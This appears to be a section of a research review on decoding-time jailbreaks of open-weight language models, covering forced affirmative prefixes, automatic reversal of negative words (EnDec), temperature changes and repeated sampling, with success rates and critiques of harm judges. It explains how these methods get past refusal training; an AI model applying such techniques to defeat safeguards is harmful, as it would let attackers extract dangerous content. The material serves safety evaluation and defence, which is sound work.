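The cleanest comparison of asking with forcing comes from Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), who used the same words for both in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*. For each harmful request, they had a language model write a short passage that sounds like a model reasoning its way towards compliance. They tested 32 open-weight models with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. Placing the passage at the end of the prompt raised attack success by 2.8 to 5.0 percentage points, while placing it at the start of the answer raised it by 34.6 to 41.4 points. The largest change was in Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, where attack success rose from 0.6% to 96.5%. Since the words were the same, the difference came from whether they appeared before or after the marker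 that opens the model's turn.

### Why the model keeps going

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested whether a forced opening keeps a model from recognizing that a request is harmful. The test used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations and here estimates whether a request is harmful. A forced opening cut the refusals of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, from 100% of harmful requests to 3%. Across four small models, the requests that now got compliance had average probe scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as high as the requests the models refused. This similarity is partly built into the method, because the probe reads the last token of the request, which the network processes before the forced words. But the result rules out the explanation that these models comply because they fail to register the harm.

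Kwon ran a more informative test on a base model, blocking attention from the early part of the answer to the forced words. The share of continuations with harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but it stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other words. A forced opening therefore influences the answer even in a model that was not trained to refuse. Most of its effect seems to be ordinary text continuation, although Kwon also found a smaller effect specific to safety-trained models.

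In the same experiments, steering Qwen2.5-1.5B at every token sometimes produced a refusal even after a forced opening. Kwon added a direction associated with harmful requests to the activations throughout the answer, which restored refusals for 42% of requests not used to compute the direction. A random direction of equal strength restored them for 13%. A separate test covered the forced words and the next 18 tokens. Steering only the first half of that stretch restored as many refusals as steering all of it, while steering only the second half restored 6%, even at double strength. A provider that wants steering to survive a forced opening would therefore have to apply it from the start, including at the forced words. These figures are a rough guide at best, because they come from one very small model and Kwon counted refusals by matching phrases.

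### A cheap attack

Attacks that search for an optimised suffix need a lot of computation and some expertise. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026), in *Sockpuppetting*, tested how much an unsophisticated attacker could achieve without any search. They used one extra line of code to force the model's response to begin by restating the request as an agreement, and tried this on 520 harmful requests. The best of three versions succeeded on 23.1% of requests with Gemma-7B, 77.1% with Llama-3.1-8B and nearly all with Qwen3-8B. Without an attack, all three models refused more than 93% of the time.

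For comparison, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis searched for a separate suffix for each of the first 100 requests. On Llama and Gemma, these suffixes did about as well as no attack, and on Qwen3-8B the forced opening beat them by up to 80 percentage points. The search used different settings from the original work on optimised suffixes, which may have weakened it, but they think it more likely that newer models are better trained to resist such suffixes.

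Qwen3-8B refused the most requests without an attack but the fewest under attack. An ordinary safety test mostly measures p(A), the probability that a model begins its response with an affirmative prefix, so a model can score very well even if p(comply | A), the probability that it complies after such a prefix, is high.

The three versions of the opening differed only in punctuation, layout and a few introductory words, yet on Qwen3-8B the second-best succeeded on just over 60% of requests. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that models are more likely to reject an opening unlike their usual style. If so, a developer who tests only one opening may badly underestimate the risk.

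When Gemma failed to comply, it often began to go along with the request and then refused, even if that made the response incoherent. The other two models sometimes did this too, Qwen least often. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis recommend training models to do it more, which is the purpose of the recovery examples in the previous section. However, a late refusal still has to use words like "cannot", and negation reversal, the subject of the next section, rewrites such words as they appear.

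Dotsinski and Eustratiadis also combined the two attacks by searching for a single string that would work on any request when placed inside the answer instead of the prompt. On Llama and Qwen, the best such string did worse than the plain forced opening. The extra computation improved the result only on Gemma, by a little over 10 points. All of these rates depend on one language model's judgments.

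### Fifty open-weight models

The largest test so far is by Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. It covers 50 models from six developers and 179 unambiguously harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers devised 23 strategies for writing an opening and made five variants of each, giving 115 forced openings per request. A publicly available model that does not refuse requests wrote most of the openings.

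To keep the comparison fair, they also gave each model each request 115 times with no prefix. The toy model complies 1.8% of the time on a single try, so in 115 independent tries it would have about an 88% chance of complying at least once without any attack. Comparing the forced prefixes with a single plain try would therefore have overstated their effect.

Two language models judged each answer. The first scored it from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone do harm, and the second labelled it harmful or not. An answer counted as a successful attack only if the first judge scored it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. Both judges received the answer without the forced opening, so the user's words could not make the model's answer look more harmful.

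The table gives the results for six large models. "Best strategy" is the success rate of whichever of the 23 strategies did best on that model. A request counts as a success if any of the five variants succeeds. The baseline for "Best strategy" is the highest success rate among 23 groups of five plain tries.

| Model | No prefix, 5 tries | Best strategy, 5 tries | No prefix, 115 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
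| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening forced in its reasoning | 0.6% | 17.3% | 0.6% | 25.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |

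Simply repeating requests raised the success rate surprisingly little on most of these models. Kimi-K2-Thinking's rate rose from 7.8% over five tries to 8.9% over 115, but it would have reached about 85% if the model had been equally likely to comply with every request. The model evidently complied with the same few requests each time and refused the rest, while a forced opening worked on those too. On such a model, forcing the opening produces answers that a user would almost never get by repeating the request.

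Larger models were no safer under this attack. In the Llama 3.1 Instruct series, the best strategy succeeded on 93.3% of requests with 8 billion parameters, 93.3% with 70 billion and 91.1% with 405 billion. Size did help against plain requests, where success over five tries fell from 67.0% to 36.3% to 23.5%. The larger Llama models were therefore better at opening with a refusal but hardly better at recovering from a forced affirmative opening. Only one family, a set of Qwen3 reasoning models, showed a clear trend with size under attack, and its larger models were more vulnerable.

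The choice of opening mattered much more. Averaged over the six models, generic affirmations succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and affirmations that mentioned the specific request succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies were more elaborate and averaged between 67% and 74%. Openings that scrambled or broke up the text did poorly. Generic affirmations probably do badly because they barely constrain the rest of the answer. After "Yes", the toy model can still continue with "but not until Saturday", but that continuation is harder after "Yes, you can open your present now". *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) compared generic and request-specific openings on three newer models. Generic openings succeeded 19% of the time and request-specific ones 56% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 78% and 83% on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and 1% for both on Claude Haiku 4.5.

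### Reasoning models

Several models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer. In the main test, Struppek and colleagues put the forced words at the start of that reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 reasoning models typically produced the harmful material in their reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks. That seems right for an open-weight model, since whoever runs it can read the reasoning, and the harmful parts were usually as well organised as an ordinary answer.

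GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, resisted this much better. It usually explained in a sentence or two why it could not help, then refused. But when the attacker skipped the reasoning and forced the opening of the final answer instead, at least one strategy succeeded on every request. The model's resistance depended on its reasoning, which a user who controls decoding can skip.

Qwen3-Next Thinking also looks fairly resistant, with a 32.4% success rate for the best strategy, but this figure depends heavily on how the two judges' verdicts are combined. Individually, one judge put the best strategy at 87.7% and the other at 97.2%. The 32.4% figure requires both to count the same answer as a success. They may have disagreed over answers with harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. In one example that Struppek and colleagues published, the first judge gave such an answer 4 out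 of 5 and the second rated it "not harmful". As a measure of how often the reasoning reveals harmful information, 32.4% is therefore best treated as a low estimate.

The researchers also wrote openings tailored to individual models, with little refinement. These succeeded on 92.2% of requests with GPT-OSS-120B and 54.8% with Qwen3-Next Thinking, which rose to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short. A model that resists a standard set of openings may therefore still be vulnerable to someone who has studied it.

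### What the attacker loses

Skipping the reasoning can make a model less capable. GPT-OSS-120B normally solves 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. When the researchers skipped its reasoning and forced an opening, its score fell by 10 to 54 percentage points under almost all strategies, and by 17 to 38 points under the three that worked best as attacks. The opening written for this model lowered the score by only 4.8 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing under most strategies.

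Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss often doesn't matter to an attacker, because many harmful requests call for facts rather than reasoning. That is plausible for the fairly general requests they used, but they did not test specialised technical requests, where the loss would hurt an attacker most.

Anyone who can force a prefix on a downloaded model could also abliterate it, or download a copy that someone else has abliterated. With five tries per request and no prefix, abliterated versions gave harmful answers to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Struppek and colleagues describe these rates as roughly equal to those of all forced-prefix strategies combined, but the combined strategies had 115 tries per request. When both methods had five tries, abliteration did better on all three models, as the best forced-prefix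 strategy reached 32.4%, 87.2% and 90.5%.

Which method gave the more detailed answers depended on the model. The researchers paired the most helpful harmful answers from each method and used GPT-5.2 to judge which gave more detail. The forced-prefix answer won 86.9% of comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B, but the abliterated model's answer won 85.8% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The Qwen results are more convincing because they went against forced prefixes, which should have benefited from having many more answers to pick from. The main attraction of a forced prefix is that it leaves the weights unchanged, and defences against retraining don't necessarily stop it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* found that such safeguards remained brittle when the attacker combined a forced prefix with malicious system instructions.

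### How far to trust the rates

The figures for all strategies together apply to an attacker who tries 115 openings and can tell which answer is useful. Someone asking about an unfamiliar and dangerous subject may not be able to tell. The best-strategy figures apply to an attacker who does less work but already knows which strategy works best on the model, which the researchers learned from the results.

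Picking the best of many answers can also amplify the judges' false positives, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. If a judge wrongly approved 1% of failed answers, and its errors were independent, 115 failures would produce at least one false success for 69% of requests. The plain tries provide a partial check. With 115 plain tries per request on Qwen3-Next Thinking, both judges approved an answer to only one of the 179 requests, so they very rarely both approve a refusal. They could still approve answers that sound cooperative but contain nothing useful, which forced openings are more likely to produce. Struppek and colleagues checked some answers by hand and found a few errors in both directions, too few in their view to change the overall pattern.

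Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required weapons experts, so detailed and confident but wrong instructions would have counted as a success. Struppek and colleagues expect most of the answers to be correct because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. That argument is weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, because the model got many more mathematics problems wrong in the setting with a 100% success rate.

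## Automatic reversal of negative words

A forced opening fixes only the first few tokens of an answer, so the model can still refuse at any later token. Suppose the toy model has a 0.5% chance of starting a refusal at each token after the child types "Yes". The probability that it completes a 200-token answer without refusing is then 0.995^200, or about 37%. Training on recovery examples lowers this probability by making a later refusal more likely.

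Negation reversal, which swaps negative words for their opposites as they appear, targets these late refusals. If the user's program stopped nine in ten of the toy model's turns to refusal, the chance per token would fall to 0.05%, and about 90% of the long answers would run to the end. (A real model's chance of refusing changes from token to token, so the numbers only show how a small risk adds up.)

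### How the replacement works

The general rule takes the token x that the decoding loop has just drawn and decides what to add to the text:

x′ = s if x meets a condition, and x′ = x otherwise, where s is a substitute chosen in advance

A forced prefix is a case of this rule in which the condition depends only on position, so the program replaces whatever the model samples in the opening. In negation reversal, the condition depends on the word, and the program checks it at every token.

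Suppose a model is reviewing a dinner at which the soup came cold. Without intervention, it writes "The food was bad. The soup came cold and nobody brought the bread." If a program replaces "bad" with "good" as soon as the model produces it, the model goes on to praise the soup, because it computes its logits only from the text so far, which now reads "The food was good". The program changes one word, and the model writes the rest of the favourable review. If the program replaced "bad" only after the review was finished, the complaint about the cold soup would remain and would no longer fit the first sentence.

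The rule is crude and would change "the food was not bad" to "the food was not good", turning mild praise into a complaint. In the same way, it can occasionally create a refusal where the model was about to comply.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack as ProMan, for probability manipulation, in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*. They renamed it EnDec, for enforced decoding, in the conference version, *Jailbreak Open-Sourced Large Language Models via Enforced Decoding* (2024). Both versions force the model to begin with an affirmative opening and reverse negative words. The attacker has downloaded an open-weight model and controls the decoding loop, but knows nothing about the subject of the harmful request and so could not write the answer unaided.

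The two versions differ in how they replace a word. ProMan forces the wanted token with a very large logit bias. EnDec lets the model produce its word and then swaps it. It also catches more words. ProMan uses a fixed list, while EnDec compares the new word x with each listed negative word n through embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and makes the swap if

sim(g(x), g(n)) ≥ η

where g gives a word's embedding, sim measures how similar two embeddings are, and η is a threshold. A word that is missing from the list but close in meaning to one on it can therefore trigger a replacement too. Zhang and colleagues needed fewer than ten pairs of words.

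Because the program acts after the model has chosen a word, it works the same whether training or steering led to that choice. In the birthday example, the parents' steering raises the probability of "No" from 24.5% to 70.5%. If the child's program turns every "No" into "Yes", she gets "Yes" 91.0% of the time without the steering and 96.5% with it. The steering makes permission more likely because it moves probability from "Maybe", which the program leaves unchanged, to "No", which it reverses. A model retrained to produce the same probabilities would also give 96.5%.

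That result depends on the safety measure producing words that the program is set up to replace. Steering that acts on the activations at every token, as in Kwon's experiments, would keep pushing the model towards refusal after each replacement, and the model might refuse in different words. Zhang and colleagues attacked only models with safety training, so their results don't show how well reversal works against steering.

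### The test on four small models

Zhang and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. They picked Vicuna-7B and ChatGLM2-6B because many people had downloaded them, and Marcoroni-7B and Llama-2-7B-LoRA-assemble because they led a public ranking of models of that size in October 2023.

They used two scores. The harm score is the share of answers that another language model labelled harmful. The word score is the share that contained no negative words or refusal phrases from a list.

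The table compares EnDec with two attacks that work through the prompt. One prompts the model to begin with the same affirmative words that EnDec forces, and the other adds an optimised suffix to the request. The table also shows results with one half of EnDec switched off. Each cell gives the harm score and then the word score.

| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM2 | Marcoroni | Llama-2-LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
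| Opening requested in the prompt | 87.3% / 28.3% | 54.2% / 56.4% | 64.0% / 82.3% | 23.7% / 80.8% |
| Optimised suffix | 76.9% / 73.5% | 21.0% / 62.5% | 49.6% / 95.4% | 40.6% / 94.8% |
| Reversal only | 68.1% / 83.1% | 50.4% / 64.2% | 71.2% / 92.7% | 30.4% / 92.3% |
| Forced opening only | 80.8% / 41.0% | 83.9% / 54.6% | 83.9% / 83.7% | 64.2% / 73.1% |
| Both (EnDec) | 95.4% / 93.5% | 92.1% / 91.9% | 88.7% / 95.2% | 85.6% / 90.0% |

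EnDec had the highest harm score on every model. On a fifth model, Mistral-7B, it reached 87.9%, compared with 43.3% for the requested opening and 12.7% for the suffix.

The comparison with the prompt attacks needs some care, since those attacks also work for people who can't change the decoding loop. The suffix attack was also at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues searched for one suffix to fit all requests, using Vicuna and three models that are not in the table, and then reused it on the rest. It did best on Vicuna. Other models sometimes treated the suffix as part of the request and answered that instead. The search took about twelve hours on two large graphics processors, while EnDec needs no search.

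Most of the attack's effect comes from the forced opening. Used alone, it gives harm scores of 64% to 84%, compared with 30% to 71% for reversal alone. Adding reversal to a forced opening raises the harm score by about 5 points on Marcoroni, 8 on ChatGLM2, 15 on Vicuna and 21 on Llama-2-LoRA. With 520 requests, the gain on Marcoroni is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, though the evidence is not strong.

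None of these rows covers plain requests, so it is hard to tell how much any of the attacks achieved. Vicuna in particular was known to be easy to attack. Asking it for an affirmative opening gave a harm score of 87.3%, higher than forcing the opening on it.

The figures also changed between the two versions of the study. The preprint gave the combined attack a harm score of 91.2% on Vicuna, 86.5% on ChatGLM2, 88.7% on Marcoroni and 68.7% on Llama-2-LoRA. The text of the conference version still quotes 86.5% for ChatGLM2, although its table has 92.1%. Catching more words could explain the rise, but some of the change may come from judging the old answers again. On ChatGLM2 and Llama-2-LoRA, the word scores are identical in both versions to two decimal places, which would be unlikely if the models had written new answers.

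A test of other openings has a related problem. The conference version reports new figures for the standard opening, but its figures for three alternatives are identical to the preprint's. As a result, the standard opening appears to beat the next best by 20 points on Llama-2-LoRA, compared with 3 points in the preprint. The preprint is the better guide because its figures are comparable with each other. In the preprint, a one-word opening did much worse than the standard one on two models, even with reversal running throughout. Its harm scores were 56.0% on ChatGLM2 and 33.3% on Llama-2-LoRA.

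### What the two scores measure

EnDec's high word scores mean very little, because the attack removes words that the score is based on. Four of the six words that the program replaces are also on the score's search list, either alone or as part of a phrase.

The two scores can differ widely. With reversal alone on Llama-2-LoRA, 92.3% of answers passed the word test but only 30.4% were judged harmful, so at least 61.9% contained no listed phrase and, according to the judge, no harm. The word test can also miss harmful answers. With only a forced opening, at least 40% of Vicuna's answers were judged harmful even though they contained a listed phrase. Zhang and colleagues explain that models often gave the harmful content along with a disclaimer, which fails the word test. They point out that EnDec is in most cases the only attack that does well on both scores, but editing the disclaimers would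 by itself tend to give it that advantage.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the threshold η on Vicuna. At the loosest of five settings, where the program replaces many words that are not really negative, the harm score fell from 95.4% to 76.7%. They attribute the drop to the damage that needless replacements do to the text. The word score did not reflect this damage and hardly changed, at 94.0% compared with 93.5%. The main test used the threshold that gave the best harm score on these same requests, and the settings on either side of it gave 81.4% and 91.2%, so the 95.4% for Vicuna is probably a little too high.

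The harm score is better evidence, but its judge was weak. Marcoroni-7B, one of the four models under attack, judged all the answers, including its own. It classified each answer as harmful or not without seeing the request. A text can be harmful in that sense without helping anyone do anything. Reversal makes this more likely because it turns a sentence condemning a crime into one approving of it, which a judge may well call harmful even if neither version contains instructions. Some of the 5 to 21 points that reversal adds could reflect this change of tone. Zhang and colleagues report a rare error in the opposite direction, in which the judge treated an answer as harmful but did not output "yes".

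Eight volunteers also compared the three attacks, in addition to the judge. Each volunteer saw ten requests, with one answer from each attack, and used common sense to pick the most harmful answer. They chose EnDec's answer 52 times out of 80, the suffix's 18 times and the requested opening's 10 times. This supports the ranking of the attacks, though the sample is small. Because the volunteers had to pick one answer each time, the result doesn't show that the winning answers were harmful in themselves.

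The error analysis covered the 24 Vicuna answers that the judge had not labelled harmful. In 20, the model went along with the request but wrote nothing overtly harmful. The other four, all responses to requests to encourage self-harm or suicide, opened agreeably but stayed within ethical bounds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is well aligned on a few topics and unsafe on most others. The 20 answers equally well support the conclusion that a model can comply in tone without providing what was asked for. The same may be true of some of the 496 answers counted as successes, which did not get the same inspection.

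More recent work on judging suggests the problem could be large. In *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five prompt attacks on 200 AdvBench requests and had five graduate students judge the answers. On Vicuna-7B, success rates ranged from 70.5% to 94.0% when measured by matching refusal phrases, but from 2.0% to 20.5% when judged by the students. A widely used harm judge based on GPT-4 was closer, but its rates exceeded the students' by an average of 27 percentage points across the study's four models. The attack with the highest phrase-matching score on Vicuna, which hides requests in code, had the lowest score from the students.

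Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, labelled 330 answers from GPT-4o-mini that had already passed a refusal filter. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed an understanding of the request and dealt with it completely. Their published accuracy figures imply that 73 answers (22%) met that standard.

Neither result can be used to correct EnDec's numbers. The attacks in both studies disguise or rewrite the request, and many of the failures occur because the model's answer no longer addresses the original request. EnDec leaves the request unchanged, so its answers probably stay on topic more often.

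### Personal data

Zhang and colleagues also used EnDec to ask for personal data. They drew 50 names from a public text collection often used for training and asked each model for an email address and a phone number for each name, making 100 requests per model. An answer counted as a leak if it contained a string formatted like an email address or phone number.

| Attack | Vicuna | ChatGLM | Marcoroni | Llama-2-LoRA |
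| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening requested in the prompt | 81% | 55% | 94% | 86% |
| Optimised suffix | 97% | 13% | 48% | 34% |
| EnDec | 100% | 91% | 95% | 88% |

These rates measure how often the models stopped declining, not how often they revealed real information. The forced opening introduced an email address or phone number, so a string of the right form was by far the most natural continuation, whether or not the model had ever seen the real one. In one published example, the four models gave four different answers when asked for the same person's email address. On two of the models, asking for the opening worked almost as well as forcing it, which also suggests that there was little resistance to overcome.

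To show that some of the data was real, Zhang and colleagues searched the web for some of the answers. For each model, they list one phone number and one email address that appear on web pages, and they found one of the phone numbers in the text collection itself. But a real phone number may not belong to the person in the question, and plausible guesses will sometimes match a real address, especially one made of a common name and a large email provider. Establishing a leak would require comparing each answer with that person's actual details and checking how often the model is right about people who were not in its training data.

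### When a compliant answer is wrong

Unlike a forced opening, reversal can introduce errors into the answer, because the program can't distinguish a "cannot" that refuses the request from one that belongs to the answer. Suppose a model explaining how to bake a cake is about to write "You cannot swap baking soda for baking powder in equal amounts." The program changes this to "You can swap", and the model may then adjust the quantities to match. The reader gets a fluent recipe that makes a bad cake. If a recipe has three such warnings, each with an independent 50% chance of containing a listed word, all three survive only one time in eight.

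Something similar happened in one of the examples Zhang and colleagues published to show that reversal works. Two replacements at the start turned a correct statement about the law into a false one, and the model elaborated on the false version before giving its advice. They present this as a success because the model stopped objecting.

Researchers have measured such losses for other attacks, using questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained or instructed models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, attacked the models, and checked the answers that came out. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of normal accuracy that an attack costs:

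tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy under attack) / normal accuracy

Accuracy under attack counts only the questions that the model answered, so refusals do not affect it. If a model is normally right 90% of the time, and 60% of the answers it gives under attack are right, the tax is one third.

The tax, or loss of accuracy, varied enormously between the eight attacks. An attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. Retraining the model to answer again reduced accuracy very little, as did filling the prompt with examples of compliance. An attack's success at getting answers did not predict whether they were right. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers to more than 99% of mathematics questions reworded to sound dangerous, but accuracy still fell by up to 26%.

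Nikolić and colleagues found that larger Llama 3.1 models lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models clearly lost less. The Anthropic researchers tested 28 attacks on Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Averaged over all models, the loss was 21.8% on the questions that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that demanded the least. For each attack, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

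Their trend probably doesn't carry over to negation reversal. Of the 28 attacks, 19 put the question into a cipher, and a more capable model loses less performance because it is better at reading ciphers. Reversal swaps in the false words after the model has chosen the right ones, so a more capable model can't prevent this. It might correct the false statement a sentence later, or it might argue for it more persuasively.

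Neither study tested negation reversal, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure accuracy. A simple, harmless experiment would be to run reversal on a model while it answers ordinary questions that it doesn't refuse, and count how many more it gets wrong than it does without reversal. Until someone does this, EnDec's harm scores are best read as rates of compliance. Compliance may be all the attacker needs when requesting persuasive or hateful writing, but it may not be enough for technical instructions, because the program reverses the sentences that say what not to do.

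### Newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the reversal test on models from 2025 or 2026. Huang and colleagues retested eleven attacks on twelve models but left out attacks that force particular tokens, which they considered unsuitable for their dataset. Struppek and colleagues attacked recent open-weight models through decoding, but only by forcing the opening of the response.

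Their results make it likely that EnDec would still get many open-weight models to comply at high rates, since the forced opening is the stronger half of the attack and still works well. The added effect of reversal is harder to predict. It should help most when a model accepts the opening and refuses later, as Gemma often did in Dotsinski and Eustratiadis's tests. It should help less when a model declines by changing the subject or offering something safer, because such a reply may contain no word on the list.

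Automatic reversal is also harder to use on models that reason before they answer, because ordinary reasoning is full of negative words. For example, a model may conclude that an approach cannot work and try another. A program that reversed every negative word would damage this reasoning along with any refusal. The attacker could reverse words only in the final answer, but by then the model may have decided to refuse, and its reasoning would still be in its context.

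## Sampling settings and the choice of unlikely tokens

A user can also get past a refusal without supplying or replacing any words. A refusal is usually the most likely of many possible answers, but the others still have some probability. The user can raise that probability through the sampling settings, ask the same question many times, or pick unlikely tokens.

Suppose the parents train the toy model to refuse firmly, so that "No" has a logit of 6 and "Yes" a logit of 1. (Leaving out "Maybe" keeps the arithmetic short.) At temperature T,

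p(Yes) = exp(1/T) / (exp(6/T) + exp(1/T)) = 1 / (1 + exp(5/T))

and the probability of at least one "Yes" in fifty independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^50.

| Settings | "Yes" on one try | At least one "Yes" in fifty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| T = 1, no cut | 0.7% | 28.5% |
| T = 2, no cut | 7.6% | 98.1% |
| T = 2, top-k = 2 | 7.6% | 98.1% |
| T = 2, top-p = 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because "No" has a probability of 92.4% at T = 2, which meets the top-p threshold on its own, so top-p sampling excludes "Yes". Greedy decoding never picks "Yes" either, so a developer who tests the model that way won't see it, however many times they ask the question.

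An answer that starts with "Yes" may still withhold permission, for example by continuing with "but not until Saturday". If 80% of the answers that start with "Yes" give permission, the chance of getting permission at least once in fifty tries at T = 1 is 23.5%, compared with 28.5% for getting a "Yes". At T = 2, the later tokens are also more random, so the rest of the answer may make no sense.

### Temperature on real models

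Yangsibo Huang and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the sampling settings can weaken refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature on seven open-weight models, some of them recent. They gave each model 2,650 requests, about half of which it should refuse, and recorded which requests it refused under greedy decoding. They then sampled ten answers to each request at three temperatures. The table shows how many of the refused requests got at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal.

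| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

On a single try, most refusals persisted, with an average of 91.9% at T = 2. These figures overstate the danger, because an answer that isn't a refusal isn't necessarily harmful. Some of the requests were harmless and a model had wrongly refused them, so answering was the better outcome.

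Raising the temperature alone also tends to ruin the text. With its usual top-p cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 99.97% of trial answers at T = 2, so Howard and colleagues switched to a cutoff that adapts to how spread out the probabilities are. An attacker who raises the temperature therefore needs a cutoff strict enough to keep the text coherent but loose enough that some answers can still open without a refusal.

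A model that departs from its most likely refusal may still refuse. On requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, 43% of its answers at a temperature of 2 departed from the usual refusal within four tokens, but about half of those refused in other words.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that raising the temperature makes models' decisions about harmful requests less consistent without making the models comply more. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and had a language model label every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, the twenty answers did not all get the same label. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6%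 at temperature 1. Some labels change even at temperature 0 because of tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and inconsistent labelling. Yet full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

Larsen suggests that answers at the higher temperature may have been too incoherent to count as compliance. Another possible reason is that raising the temperature makes the less likely answer more probable. If "Yes" had a logit of 6 and "No" a logit of 1, going from T = 1 to T = 2 would raise the chance of a refusal from 0.7% to 7.6%. Many of the unstable requests were ones that a model might reasonably either answer or refuse. Of the requests about copyrighted text, 89.3% fell below Larsen's threshold for stability, while none of the fifteen about self-harm did.

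Reasoning models may be more sensitive. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model dropped from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Changing top-k or top-p made no significant difference.

### Ten thousand tries

Repeated sampling exposes far more harmful answers than changing the temperature does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests with no attack added. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

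| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4 look about equally safe under greedy decoding. But after 10,000 tries, Phi-4 has given a harmful answer to fewer than half as many requests as the other two. A greedy test shows only the answer a model gives when it picks the most likely token at each step, not how likely its other answers are.

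The judge's false positives also add up over so many answers, but the result for Olmo-3-7B limits their possible effect. The judge found a success, real or false, for only 17.9% of Olmo's requests, so if errors fall evenly across requests, it wrongly accepted at most about one answer in 50,000. The same error rate on Llama-3.1-8B would account for about 18 of its 74 percentage points, though the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's answers.

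Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also estimated the probabilities indirectly. They sampled from a version of the model steered towards compliance, then weighted each answer by p/q, where p is the original model's probability of producing it and q is the steered version's. If the steered toy model outputs "Yes" half the time and the original does so 0.7% of the time, each "Yes" counts as 0.014 of a success, and the average over all samples is 0.7%. The method matched the direct estimates with ten to twenty times fewer samples.

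They used it to test 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, none written as an attack. For one request about spreading prejudice, the most successful rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. Ten thousand samples are too few to confirm a figure as small as 1 in 8 million, but enough to distinguish it easily from 28%. A user who fails with one wording may therefore do better to reword the request than to repeat it.

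Repeated sampling also defeats some unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Leak@k* (2025) describes how drawing one unlikely sensitive token makes the sensitive tokens that follow much more likely. This has the same effect as a forced opening, except that the token comes up by chance.

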